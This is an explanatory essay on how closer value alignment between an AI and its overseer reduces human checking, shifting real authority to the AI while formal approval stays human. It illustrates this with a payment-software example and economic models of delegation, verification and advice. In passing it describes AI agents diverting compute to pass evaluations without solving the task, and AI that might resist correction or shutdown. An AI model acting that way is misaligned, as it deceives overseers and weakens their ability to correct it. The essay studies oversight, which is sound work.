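# How Better Value Alignment Can Shift Real Authority from Humans to AI

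## Formal authority, real authority and what alignment means here

Formal authority is the right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over what gets decided. Economists drew the distinction to describe firms and governments, where superiors often approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes. Researchers now apply it to people who supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They argue that the more closely an AI's choices match what a person prefers, the less she gains by checking them, so she checks less and knows less about what she approves. On this account, she keeps the formal authority to overrule the AI, but real authority passes to the AI.

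Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes software that monitors a mailbox for suppliers' invoices, reads them and shows draft entries to human "agent supervisors". Microsoft requires a person to review and approve every draft before it enters the accounts. Imagine a more capable system that also prepares the weekly payment run, choosing which invoices to pay now, which early-payment discounts to take and which suppliers can wait. A finance manager must sign the run before any money leaves. In the first weeks she opens most of the invoices and reorders several payments. Then the vendor adjusts the software to her company's priorities, and she finds less and less to change in an hour of checking. A year later she signs forty payments in two minutes. She can still remove any payment, but the software's ranking now determines who gets paid.

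The principal is the person or body that holds the right to decide. The agent is the human or AI that investigates, proposes and carries out a course of action on the principal's behalf. The payment software acts for the company, but the finance manager can stand in as the principal because she holds the right to sign and shares the company's aims. If she hands the checking to a clerk, the clerk is a reviewer.

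*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) introduced the model on which the claim about AI is based. A principal and an agent face several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one project would be very bad for the principal, and at least one would be very bad for the agent. The agent investigates and makes a recommendation, and the principal can investigate too. If she finds out what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. If she finds out nothing, she accepts the agent's recommendation, because picking blindly risks a disaster and doing nothing earns nothing. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without the information needed to judge it, and they say that the agent then has real authority.

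The principal's expected payoff from accepting the agent's proposal depends on congruence, written α, which is the share of her best possible payoff that she can expect when the agent gets its preferred option. In the simplest case, there are only two serious options, one of them is worthless to her, and α is the probability that she and the agent prefer the same one. If the best payment run would save the company £1,000, signing without checking is worth £900 on average when α is 0.9 and £300 when α is 0.3. Both are better than getting nothing, so an uninformed manager signs in either case. But congruence affects whether she investigates first, because knowing the right option would gain her £100 on average when α is 0.9 and £700 when α is 0.3.

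A manager who knows she would have chosen differently, but lets a small matter pass to encourage her staff, is using her authority sparingly, which Aghion and Tirole treat separately from rubber-stamping. An uninformed principal can also keep some leverage. In a variant of the model where one of the agent's attractive options would harm the principal, she can refuse to sign until the agent produces verifiable evidence that rules that option out. Accounts departments do something similar when they demand a matching purchase order with every invoice.

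### Where the distinction comes from

The German sociologist Max Weber described the idea before these terms existed. In *Bureaucracy*, part of his *Economy and Society*, he wrote that a political master confronts trained officials as "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true whether the master was a monarch, a president, a parliament or the people voting in referendums. Frederick the Great issued angry decrees on abolishing serfdom, but his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. However, Weber did not think useful work was enough to give people power, because slaves did indispensable work in slave economies and gained no power from it. By the same reasoning, an AI that processes every invoice has no real authority as long as the manager knows which payments she wants and can tell whether they were made.

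Weber described officials who protected their position through secrecy, and he thought bureaucrats prefer a poorly informed parliament. The finance manager is uninformed for a different reason. She can open any invoice, but she stops opening them because doing so rarely changes her mind.

Herbert Simon (1951) analyzed authority through contracts in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*. A seller agrees to deliver a particular good, whereas an employee agrees to let the employer choose the tasks later. Simon defined a boss as exercising authority when the worker lets the boss decide what the worker does, which the worker accepts only within an "area of acceptance". This definition identifies who selects the action but does not address whether the boss knows enough to select a good one.

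Aghion and Tirole combine Simon's right to select with Weber's gap in knowledge. They note that shareholders have limited control over the board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions. At every step the superior could reverse the decision, but she holds back when the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims do not conflict too sharply. Both conditions matter, because a superior who knew as much as the subordinate would decide for herself, and one who expected their aims to clash badly would have good reason to find out more.

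Formal and real authority can separate because real authority depends on knowledge, which a company cannot assign by rule. A company can write a rule that gives someone the right to sign payments, but the signer still has to spend time learning about them, and whoever prepared them has already done so.

### Alignment, reliability, perceived alignment and trust

Discussions of AI oversight often fail to distinguish an AI's value alignment, its accuracy, people's opinion of it, and their opinion of AI in general, though each can change without the others. Value alignment is high congruence, meaning that the AI's choices serve the principal's preferences. Suppose the payment software used to rank invoices by the size of the discount, and an update makes it put small, fragile suppliers first, as the company prefers. The update improves the software's alignment but doesn't change how accurately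 it reads contracts. Nobody has told the manager about the update, so her opinions of this software and of AI in general haven't changed either.

Reliability is the probability that the AI finds out what the options are worth. It would rise if the software gained access to the supplier contracts and could work out the cost of late payment for 95 invoices in 100 instead of 80, even if its priorities stayed the same and the manager remained unsuspecting. Aghion and Tirole treat the agent's information separately from congruence, and in a footnote they name relative competence as a further influence on who gets authority. In their model, an agent that has learned nothing admits it and proposes nothing, whereas a language model that has misread a contract will often propose a payment anyway. A manager therefore has reason to check for both mistaken facts and different priorities, so a fall in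 checking after the software becomes more accurate is weak evidence of what better alignment would do.

The manager's behavior depends on perceived congruence, meaning how aligned she believes the AI is. That belief can change while the actual alignment stays the same, for example when a colleague at another firm assures her, rightly or wrongly, that the software follows company policy to the letter. Aghion and Tirole did not need to separate perceived from actual congruence because their principal knows how closely the agent's preferences match hers. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call that kind of assumption unrealistic for AI systems. Their principal is uncertain about an AI's values, its accuracy and its "reach", meaning the acts it has available. Reach also belongs on the list of things to hold fixed. PYMNTS's *How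 CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), a trade-press article, describes finance agents that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments. A manager has more to fear from such a system than from one that only writes drafts, even if both have the same priorities.

Herrmann and colleagues also use a theorem by Dorst and colleagues (2021) to show that alignment is not enough without reliability. Even a principal whose values are identical to an AI's should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" its beliefs. This means that whenever she learns that the AI expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she comes to expect at least that amount too. Handing over one type of decision requires much less, and can make sense even with a moderately misaligned AI if it is accurate enough.

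General trust is a looser attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to a system or to AI systems as a class. News of an AI-assisted fraud at another company might lower it without changing the manager's view of her own software's priorities and accuracy. People can also agree with an AI's values and still refuse to let it act. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. One advisor recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another matched the participant's values only in its recommendation, and the third only in its reasons. When asked which advisor they would consult about the dilemmas, participants most often chose the one that matched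 only in its reasons (40% of choices). For new tasks, their preference moved towards the fully matching advisor, but they rejected all three in 12% of choices when the advisor would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act for them.

The tasks were hypothetical and the participants had no working history with the advisors, so the refusals may reflect how people treat a new advisor more than how they would treat software they had used for a year. Park and colleagues' distinction is still useful, because congruence concerns decisions, and software might rank payments just as the manager would but for reasons she would reject. α would then look high until circumstances changed and those reasons began to favour a different ranking.

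In the claim about authority, value alignment always means congruence with the principal. This can be confused with another common meaning of "alignment", which AI companies use for training a model towards values they have chosen, such as honesty and avoiding harm. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Taejin Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after such training in 20 business scenarios. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. A model can satisfy its vendor's standard and still be a poor fit for the priorities of a company that uses it.

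### How the idea reached AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, proposed using the Aghion–Tirole model to study human control of AI. They started from the observation that nobody can write a contract, or a reward function (the rule that scores an AI's behaviour), that covers every situation. Since gaps are unavoidable, somebody must have the right to decide what happens in them, and economists had developed the theory of authority to study who holds that right. They call an AI misaligned whenever the reward function it acts on differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans.

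Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarized formal authority as the right to implement one's preferred choice and real authority as the capacity to implement it in practice. In the model they summarized, an agent has less reason to learn about its surroundings when the principal has both the right to intervene and the information to use it. A principal can therefore sometimes gain by staying ignorant, because this makes a promise to leave the agent alone credible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were mainly interested in the AI's incentives, and inferred that an AI's beliefs about what humans know might affect its behaviour, including how much it tells them. They called this idea speculative because it concerned AI systems that might act strategically to resist correction or shutdown.

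The claim that better alignment can shift real authority to AI uses the other half of the same model, the principal's own reason to investigate, and doesn't require the AI to scheme. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the classic principal–agent problem, applied to AI, as one of agents whose motivations differ from the principal's. Here the problem starts as that difference shrinks, because the principal then has less reason to investigate.

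Other writers have since applied the distinction to the workplace. Taejin Park argues that when an AI system supplies the options and frames the trade-offs, it can gain real authority even though managers keep formal sign-off. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) considers the staff below them and asks whether the worker doing a task may act on AI-assisted judgement or must send the AI's output to a supervisor with formal authority.

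Many people seem to want an arrangement that could leave formal authority with humans and real authority with AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults across 45 scenarios from work and everyday life. In their written answers, respondents leaned towards letting AI do large parts of a task while people kept oversight, approval or the final decision. A survey of preferences cannot show whether the approval they wish to keep would still control anything.

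### Three effects to test separately

Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, looking back at whom past decisions benefited, and counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. They warn that the count misleads when subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. It also misleads when an agent is well aligned, because a manager who studies all forty payments and agrees with each one overrules the software exactly as often as a manager who studies none. Looking at who benefited does not help either, since both managers get most of what they want. Researchers can learn more by testing directly for each part of the claim, which is that people check less, gather less information and become less able to override the AI.

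Checking means examining the proposal, for instance by opening the invoice behind a payment and comparing it with the order. Time spent and documents opened are reasonable measures of checking. A fair test would raise the software's congruence, let the manager learn that it had risen, and hold accuracy fixed.

Information gathering means learning what the proposal does not contain, such as which suppliers are close to failing, or which payments the software considered and left out. A manager can read every invoice in the run and know none of this. One could test whether she knows it by asking her, as she signs, to describe the best alternative run and explain why it was rejected. Aghion and Tirole represent both inspection and information gathering with a single quantity, E, the probability that the principal becomes informed about all the options. But AI software can make a proposal very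 quick to inspect, with summaries and links to every source, without giving the manager any information about the options it left out.

Capacity to override is the knowledge, skill, time and access that a manager would need to replace the AI's choice with a better one. A manager who becomes suspicious can go back to reading invoices the same day, but lost skill may take months to rebuild. The basic Aghion–Tirole model covers a single decision, so it doesn't show capacity declining over time, but Aghion and Tirole note that a principal may become better at monitoring with experience. If so, a manager who stops checking also stops learning how to check, and her next attempt takes more effort. The direct test of capacity is to have her prepare the payment run without the software. A manager who has signed runs unread for a month might pass easily, while one who has read every run for years might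 fail because only the software still has access to the supplier records.

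## Why a principal checks less when the AI's preferences match

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal weighs the effort of learning more against what she would gain from it. When the agent's preferences are closer to hers, she gains less from learning more but the effort is the same, so she checks less.

### The checking condition

The principal keeps formal authority throughout. Her favourite project would earn her B, the agent's favourite would earn her αB on average, and doing nothing would earn her zero. She and the agent investigate at the same time. With probability e, the agent learns what every project is worth, and otherwise it learns nothing. The principal learns the same with probability E, and investigating lowers her payoff by g(E).

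If she is informed, she earns B. If only the agent is informed, she signs its proposal and earns αB on average. If neither of them has learned anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

Suppose she considers checking slightly more. Being informed is worth B to her and being uninformed is worth αeB, so she gains the difference each time extra checking makes her informed. The extra checking also costs her effort, at the rate g′(E). She checks up to the point where the gain equals the cost:

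(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

The left side is the principal's expected loss from being uninformed. It shrinks as the agent becomes more congruent or more reliable, and it grows with the stakes. Aghion and Tirole assume that each increase in certainty takes more effort than the last, so g′ rises with E, and the principal checks less when the expected loss is smaller.

Suppose B = 1, checking costs E²/2, and the payment software learns what the options are worth 90% of the time. The marginal cost of checking is then E, so the finance manager sets E = 1 − 0.9α. When their preferences match half the time (α = 0.5), she is informed 55% of the time. A run she would have rejected goes through 20% of the time, because she must be uninformed (0.45), the software must be informed (0.9) and their preferences must differ (0.5). When α is 0.95, she is informed 14.5% of the time, but unwanted runs go through only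 4% of the time. Her payoff after checking costs rises from 0.60 to 0.87.

The manager is better off by her own standards, but the software now decides in 77% of cases, up from about 40%. If it proposes a run she wouldn't want, she has a 14.5% chance of catching it, down from 55%.

Even in this example, unwanted runs can become more common as alignment improves. They are most common when α is 0.5. When α is 0.1, the manager is informed 91% of the time, and only 7% of runs are unwanted ones she didn't catch.

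The condition multiplies congruence by reliability, so it is hard to tell from a manager's behaviour which of them has changed. She checks as much when α is 0.5 and e is 0.9 as when the two values are swapped. The multiplication also means that alignment has little effect on checking when the software seldom finds anything. If e is 0.1, raising α from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers E only from 0.95 to 0.905. If e is 0.9, the same increase cuts her checking by nearly three quarters. As AI systems become more reliable, each further gain in alignment should therefore reduce checking by more.

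If the manager waits for a proposal before she investigates, reliability drops out of the condition, because a proposal means the software has found something. The condition becomes (1 − α)B = g′(E), and she is informed 50% of the time when α is 0.5 and 5% of the time when it is 0.95. This requires the software to make no proposal when it has found nothing. If it always proposes a run, and a mistaken run is worth nothing to her, then an unchecked proposal is worth αeB again and the original condition returns.

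### Checking against a deadline

Aghion and Tirole also modeled a case where the principal investigates after the proposal arrives, and investigating delays her decision. Suppose the finance manager has ten hours to approve a run, and supplier discounts lapse steadily, so the run is worth B for every hour left when she signs. If she signs it unread, it is worth αB per remaining hour on average. While she investigates, she has a constant chance λ per hour of learning what all the options are worth.

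Another hour of looking costs her αB, because an unread run would already be earning that much. If she makes the discovery, she gains an extra (1 − α)B for every hour that remains. Ignoring discounting over so short a period, she should therefore stop looking when

α/(1 − α) = λ × hours remaining.

If α/(1 − α) is at least λ times the length of the whole day, she signs without reading anything. The results below use a discovery rate of 1 per hour.

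| Congruence (α) | Hours spent looking, at most | Proposals that are unwanted and get signed | Payoff, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.006% | 90.0% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.05% | 90.0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.7% | 90.4% |
| 0.91 | 0 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 5% | 95% |

In this version, unwanted runs become more common as the software becomes better aligned, until α reaches about 0.91. The manager had almost complete protection from them when α was 0.5, but she gives it up because an hour of delay now reduces her payoff more than the mistakes it would prevent. Her payoff hardly changes as a result, and it never falls. In both versions, better alignment reduces checking and makes the principal better off, but the number of unwanted decisions depends on how quickly she can find things out and how much doing so reduces her payoff.

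Shorter deadlines reduce checking, as better alignment does. At an α of 0.8, the manager would spend up to six hours looking in a ten-hour day, one hour in a five-hour day, and none in a four-hour day. Aghion and Tirole point out that an agent with an unwelcome project might therefore want to propose it late, although the principal could learn to treat lateness as a warning.

### Many agents, several approvers and performance pay

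A superior with m identical subordinates has to divide her attention. Aghion and Tirole make her cost depend on the total amount of checking, so the condition becomes

(1 − αe)B = g′(mE).

With the quadratic cost from the first example, the manager does the same total amount of checking however many agents she has. If ten copies of the software each prepare a run, she is informed about any one run 5.5% of the time when α is 0.5, and 1.45% of the time when α is 0.95. When α is 0.5, overload raises the share of runs that are unwanted and get through from 20% to 43%. When α is 0.95, that share rises only from 3.8% to 4.4%, because she was already checking so little.

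Better alignment gives her less reason to check each agent and more reason to run additional ones. An agent she doesn't check still earns her αeB on average, which is 0.45 at an α of 0.5 and 0.86 at 0.95. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior would take on an unlimited number of subordinates if they cost nothing to employ, and AI agents are cheap to copy.

Writers on AI agents usually describe this as a problem of volume. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats overseeing a large fleet as a matter of deciding which agents to scrutinize. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can review, and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly fails. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that people's capacity to verify AI work will limit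 growth across the whole economy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a press report that the payments company Stripe's coding agents propose more than 1,300 code changes a week, subject to human approval. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would occupy more than five people full time. The same work points out that the figure doesn't measure how closely anyone reads the changes or whether the reviewers ever change a verdict.

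Adding approvers does not necessarily help. Suppose two partners split the profit equally and each can investigate the run. Each gets only half the benefit of checking and knows the other may do it. In the quadratic example with α at 0.5, the chance that at least one of them is informed is 38%, compared with 55% for a single owner. With α at 0.95, the chances are 13% and 14.5%. Aghion and Tirole add that the result can reverse when the effort required rises very steeply as one person checks more, because two people can then divide work that neither could do alone.

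Performance pay also increases a subordinate's real authority. A bonus for profitable projects makes him search harder, so he has a proposal more often. It also leaves the principal with less of the profit, so she investigates less. If the bonus outweighs his private interests, he always recommends the project she prefers. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why General Electric's head office in the 1980s gave managers of the mature businesses strict financial targets and little attention, but involved itself closely in aerospace and medical equipment, where good targets were harder to design.

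Companies don't pay bonuses to payment software. The closest counterpart is training or configuring the software to share the company's priorities, which would be a rise in α in Aghion and Tirole's model. They mention that a principal might raise α among human staff through recruitment, training and rules that limit what subordinates may do, but they take α as given.

### What changes when the agent is an AI

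A human subordinate also chooses how hard to work. He increases his effort until (1 − E)b equals its marginal cost, where b is what he gains from his favourite project. The less his superior knows, the more likely he is to get his way, so the harder he searches. Suppose a clerk works out the best ranking of payments 60% of the time when his manager often intervenes and 90% when she leaves him alone. If α is 0.8, relying on him without checking is worth 0.48 to the manager in the first case and 0.72 in the second. Aghion and Tirole call this a trade-off between control and initiative. It can justify a principal taking on more subordinates than she can properly watch, or even giving up her formal authority.

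How often payment software finds the right answer, e, depends on its training, access to records and computing time, not on whether the manager opens invoices. Because checking less doesn't raise e, she no longer gains extra initiative by giving up control.

As preferences become better matched, a principal's checking should fall less sharply with an AI than with a person. When a human subordinate's preferences move closer to his superior's, she interferes less, so he works harder and becomes more reliable, which gives her another reason not to check. With an AI, only the initial reduction in checking occurs.

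If e doesn't depend on who holds the right to decide, the principal also loses the main argument for giving up formal authority, and in this model she can never do better by giving it up. But the right becomes worth very little as the AI's preferences move closer to hers. In the quadratic example, a manager who could no longer overrule the software would lose 0.146 when α is 0.5 and only 0.0055 when α is 0.95. In the second case, a small administrative saving would be enough to make handing over the decision look sensible. Park cites a related result by Wouter Dessein (2002), that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

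An AI might still respond to being watched, though differently from the clerk. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models AI agents that divide a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it. The owner keeps formal authority but cannot reverse an allocation the agent has already carried out. In one extension, owners pay for verification that reduces the agent's incentive to divert capacity. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring models of this kind, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and closer supervision improves behaviour. A principal who relaxed her checks on such an AI would catch less and also face more diversion. Pinter finds that when every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and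 part of the improvement disappears.

### Where the result depends on its assumptions

In the model, an uninformed principal would rather accept a proposal than do nothing. This assumption is reasonable for a payment run, because paying no suppliers would also hurt the company. It is less reasonable for a request to change a supplier's bank details, where waiting does little harm and a bad approval could lose the entire payment.

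Suppose the principal loses L from an unwanted choice instead of earning nothing. Approving a proposal unread is then worth αB − (1 − α)L, which is positive only when α is above L/(B + L). If L is nine times B, α must exceed 0.9. Below that level she rejects anything she has not investigated, so the agent has no real authority and changes in congruence don't affect how much she checks. Above it, she checks less as α rises, as before, but starts from a much higher level. If she investigates after receiving a proposal, the condition is (1 − α)(B + L) = g′(E). With the quadratic cost and L still nine times B, she is informed half the time at an α of 0.95, compared with 5% of the time when an unwanted choice earns her nothing. At an α of 0.99 she is informed 10% of the time. A large potential loss therefore raises the congruence an agent needs to gain real authority, but a sufficiently well-aligned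 agent still gains it.

The model also assumes that a principal who investigates learns enough to pick her own favourite. But a manager may be able to recognise an unwanted run without being able to prepare a better one. She can then only reject it, so checking gains her (1 − α)L, the harm she avoids, which is zero if unwanted runs are harmless. A manager who can no longer override the AI with a better run of her own therefore has less reason to check. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a similar choice for someone who must either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. Accepting can be rational even when the person would be more accurate than the AI, because solving the problem takes effort.

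Aghion and Tirole assume that starting to check takes almost no effort, so their principal always checks at least a little. Real checks often take some effort to start, such as logging in to another system or asking a colleague for a contract. In the quadratic example, the manager can gain at most (1 − αe)²/2 from checking. If getting started lowers her payoff by 0.02, or 2% of her best payoff, she stops checking completely once α passes 0.89. An average across managers would then obscure the difference between those who investigate properly and those who do nothing.

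Better AI could also reduce the effort that checking takes, which the condition assumes stays the same. To keep the manager as well informed at an α of 0.95 as she was at 0.5, checking would have to take about a quarter of the effort it did before. Whether an agent would choose to share information that makes checking easier is a separate question in Aghion and Tirole's model.

Finally, the guarantee that alignment makes the principal better off depends on her knowing α. If she overestimates it, she checks less than she should, and alignment may not make her better off.

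### What newer models of verification add

Several recent models describe people who check AI output directly. They vary the AI's accuracy but leave out its preferences, so they support the claim about alignment only by analogy. The analogy works for the incentive to check, since accuracy and alignment both make a proposal less likely to need changing and so less worth checking. It works less well for checking itself, because a reviewer can find a wrong figure by comparing it with the original invoice, but to notice an unwanted priority she has to know what else the software could have done.

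*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and verify the result, redoing the task if she finds an error. The benefit of verification is proportional to the AI's failure rate, much as the benefit of checking in Aghion and Tirole's model is proportional to 1 − αe. With the paper's example payoffs, in which the worker succeeds 75% of the time alone, a worker of middling speed and middling skill at checking verifies less as the AI improves, and stops entirely once the AI succeeds 87.5% of the time.

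Delegation can switch abruptly. Consider a fast worker who is poor at spotting errors. With the same payoffs, she does the task by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, she delegates everything and checks nothing, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the lost accuracy. The success rate drops from 75% to 70%, and her employer is worse off. This loss depends on the worker and the employer valuing success differently. If they had the same stakes and costs, better AI could not make the employer worse off. The switch is abrupt because the worker's payoff changes in proportion to how much she delegates. When Huang and colleagues add a rising cost of delegation, the change becomes gradual.

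Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert diagnosis on every condition in 45% of cases. With AI help, the clinician did so in 39% of cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 37%. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors. They present this as a demonstration of the method, and it cannot show why the clinician missed the rest.

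Other models give different results for the errors that remain. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search with a constant chance per minute of finding a defect, if there is one. In its example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it means losing ten hours. A reviewer who knows the AI's error rate should spend about 12 minutes on each draft when 10% are defective and less than one minute when 1% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect. Better AI therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the share of defective drafts that go out until the error rate falls below 0.85%, when she stops checking. Whether this share stays exactly constant depends on the search process. If the reviewer stops at the first defect she finds, for example, slightly more defects escape as the AI improves.

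Lijo tested part of this model on an AI reviewer that checked figures in briefs drawn from company filings. The reviewer checked more when its instructions stated a higher error rate, but it switched between checking almost nothing and almost everything near the point where checking broke even under the costs in its instructions. The behavior of an AI given explicit costs is weak evidence about human reviewers, who seldom know the costs or the error rate.

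Less checking can also free people for other work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide a fixed amount of effort among projects. As the AI becomes more capable, they put less effort into each project and complete more projects, and total output rises as long as they judge the AI's ability correctly. In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), users choose between a cheap model that fabricates information 20% of the time and a more expensive one that does so 13% of the time. In some market conditions, they do best by using the cheap model and verifying more. Both models treat checking as one of several inputs, which people reduce when another input does the same job with fewer resources.

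The incentive is weaker still when the principal hires somebody else to check. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal receives the whole benefit of her own investigation, whereas a reviewer receives only what she is paid. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rare, according to Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If a reviewer earns a fixed reward for each correct result, her effort affects the result only when the AI has made an error. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reward must therefore be ten times larger to get the same effort. Yin and colleagues showed that even under more elaborate schemes, the necessary pay rises without limit if it depends only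 on the accuracy of the final output. The same arithmetic would apply to a clerk who earns a bonus whenever the finance manager is happy with the final payment run. As the software's priorities approach the manager's, the clerk can collect nearly every bonus without opening an invoice.

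## What a well-aligned AI tells its principal

The effort needed to check a payment run depends partly on what the software supplies with it. A link from each payment to its contract, or a list of suppliers close to failing, could save the finance manager hours. Software that shares her priorities has less reason to withhold such help. Better alignment could therefore make checking easier but less worthwhile, and she might end up knowing more than before.

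### When a subordinate volunteers information

Aghion and Tirole extend their model by giving the agent initial knowledge that would make the principal's investigation easier, such as which few projects are worth examining. If the agent shares this knowledge, additional checking takes the principal less effort, and she becomes informed more often. The agent therefore shares it only if it gains from having a better-informed principal.

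Let b be the agent's payoff from its own favourite project, and β the share of b that it can expect from the principal's favourite. β measures congruence from the agent's side, and in the simple case with two serious options it equals α. An informed principal's choice is worth βb to the agent. Her ignorance is worth eb, because the agent then gets its favourite whenever it has found one. The agent volunteers what it knows when

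β > e.

An AI can gain from having an informed principal, even one who might overrule it, because she may find a good project when it has found none. Suppose their alignment, β, is 0.8. An AI that finds a good project 60% of the time gains from an informed principal, but one that finds it 90% of the time does better if she stays uninformed. A more reliable AI must therefore be more closely aligned before it has this reason to share information. At β = 1, any AI that sometimes fails gains from an informed principal, so communication can increase with alignment.

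The order of events matters too. Suppose the manager investigates only after a proposal arrives, and the software proposes only when it knows the answer. Her investigation can then do nothing except replace b with βb, so the software gains nothing by helping her. The condition β > e applies again if the software always proposes something and gets nothing from a mistaken run, because her checks then protect it from its own errors.

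Aghion and Tirole also ask whether an agent would share more if it held formal authority. An agent that nobody can overrule loses nothing by informing the principal, so in their basic model it shares at least as much as a subordinate does. They find a possible exception when congruence is high and sharing takes effort. Formal authority makes a human agent work harder, and one who almost always finds the answer alone may not bother to inform anyone. This exception doesn't apply to payment software whose e stays the same whoever decides. In the quadratic example, such software always gains at least as much from informing the manager when she cannot overrule it as when she can.

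All of this describes an agent that weighs its own payoff. A vendor can also program software to attach the contracts to every run, whatever the software's priorities are.

### How much an adviser can convey without proof

Sometimes the manager cannot verify what the software tells her. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a well-informed sender reporting to a receiver, who then acts. They found that in equilibrium, a sender whose preferences differ from the receiver's in effect divides the possible values into ranges and reports only which range the true value falls in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist but confirmed the theorem.

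Suppose the right amount to pay suppliers this week is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100,000. The software has this figure, but its target is always £10,000 higher. If the manager believed exact figures, the software would add £10,000 to each one, so she cannot take them at face value. It can still credibly tell her whether the right amount is below or above £30,000. She then pays the midpoint of the reported range, which is £15,000 or £65,000. When the right amount is exactly £30,000, the software's target is £40,000, which is equally far from both payments. Below £30,000 the lower payment is closer to its target, and above £30,000 the higher one is, so it has no reason to misreport the range.

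*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) restates Crawford and Sobel's formula for this case. If g is the adviser's bias as a fraction of the full range, the number of ranges N is the smallest whole number that is at least −½ + ½√(1 + 2/g). The remaining average squared error is 1/(12N²) + g²(N² − 1)/3. The errors below are the square roots of such averages.

| Software's bias | Ranges it can credibly report | Error if the manager decides on its advice | Error if the software decides |
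|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 1 | £28,900 | £25,000 |
| £10,000 | 2 | £17,600 | £10,000 |
| £1,000 | 7 | £5,700 | £1,000 |
| £100 | 22 | £1,800 | £100 |

Better alignment makes the software's advice more precise, but the error from letting the software decide falls even faster. At a bias of £10,000 the manager's error is less than twice the software's, and at £100 it is 18 times as large. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein used this framework to compare delegation with asking for advice. He found that delegation does better unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty, and that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The finance manager's signature is a veto, so closer alignment weakens the case for keeping it while also improving the software's advice.

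Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) note in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that advice can work as well as delegation, or better, when the principal doesn't know which way the adviser leans or when advisers dislike lying. They tested this with 466 participants in Amsterdam, who played as managers and workers. Only the worker knew which of four situations had occurred. In three of them both players preferred the same project, and in the fourth they had opposing preferences. The combined chance of the three shared-interest situations was 40%, 60% or 75%, depending on the group.

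Workers' messages became somewhat more informative as alignment rose. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the true situation and the message rose from 0.67 to 0.70 to 0.74. The association between the message and the manager's choice rose much more, from 0.41 to 0.65 to 0.75. The 40% and 75% groups chose from different sets of messages, so they are hard to compare directly, but comparisons between groups with the same options show the same pattern.

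Better alignment did not make workers more candid when interests conflicted. In the fourth situation, they admitted the conflict or declined to give advice in 12% of cases at the lowest level of alignment and in only 2% at the highest. Managers relied most on messages from the most aligned workers, who were the least likely to reveal a conflict.

When managers could choose between asking for advice and delegating, alignment had no significant effect on how often they delegated (29%, 35% and 37%). But the share of managers' choices that gave workers complete freedom rose from 1% to 3% to 29%.

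### Boards that learn more by monitoring less

Adams and Ferreira study a chief executive who needs his board's advice but dislikes its interference. The directors have useful expertise, but they can apply it only if they know which set of projects is relevant, and often only he can tell them. Once they know, they give better advice but have more reason to impose their own choice. The board's independence, I, runs from 0 to 1, and a more independent board finds it easier to overrule him. The board takes control with probability I(σ² + g²) if it is informed and Ig² if it is not, where g is his bias and σ² is the average squared error that remains when the board advises him.

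Suppose g is 0.1 and the chief executive values staying in control at 4, a large value compared with the losses from a poorly chosen project. He tells a fully independent board nothing, and it takes control 1% of the time. But he confides in a board whose independence is 0.43 or less. A board at 0.43 is less willing to overrule him, yet it takes control about 1.8% of the time because it knows what is at stake. If the board depends entirely on him for the information, the shareholders' expected loss is also less than half as large.

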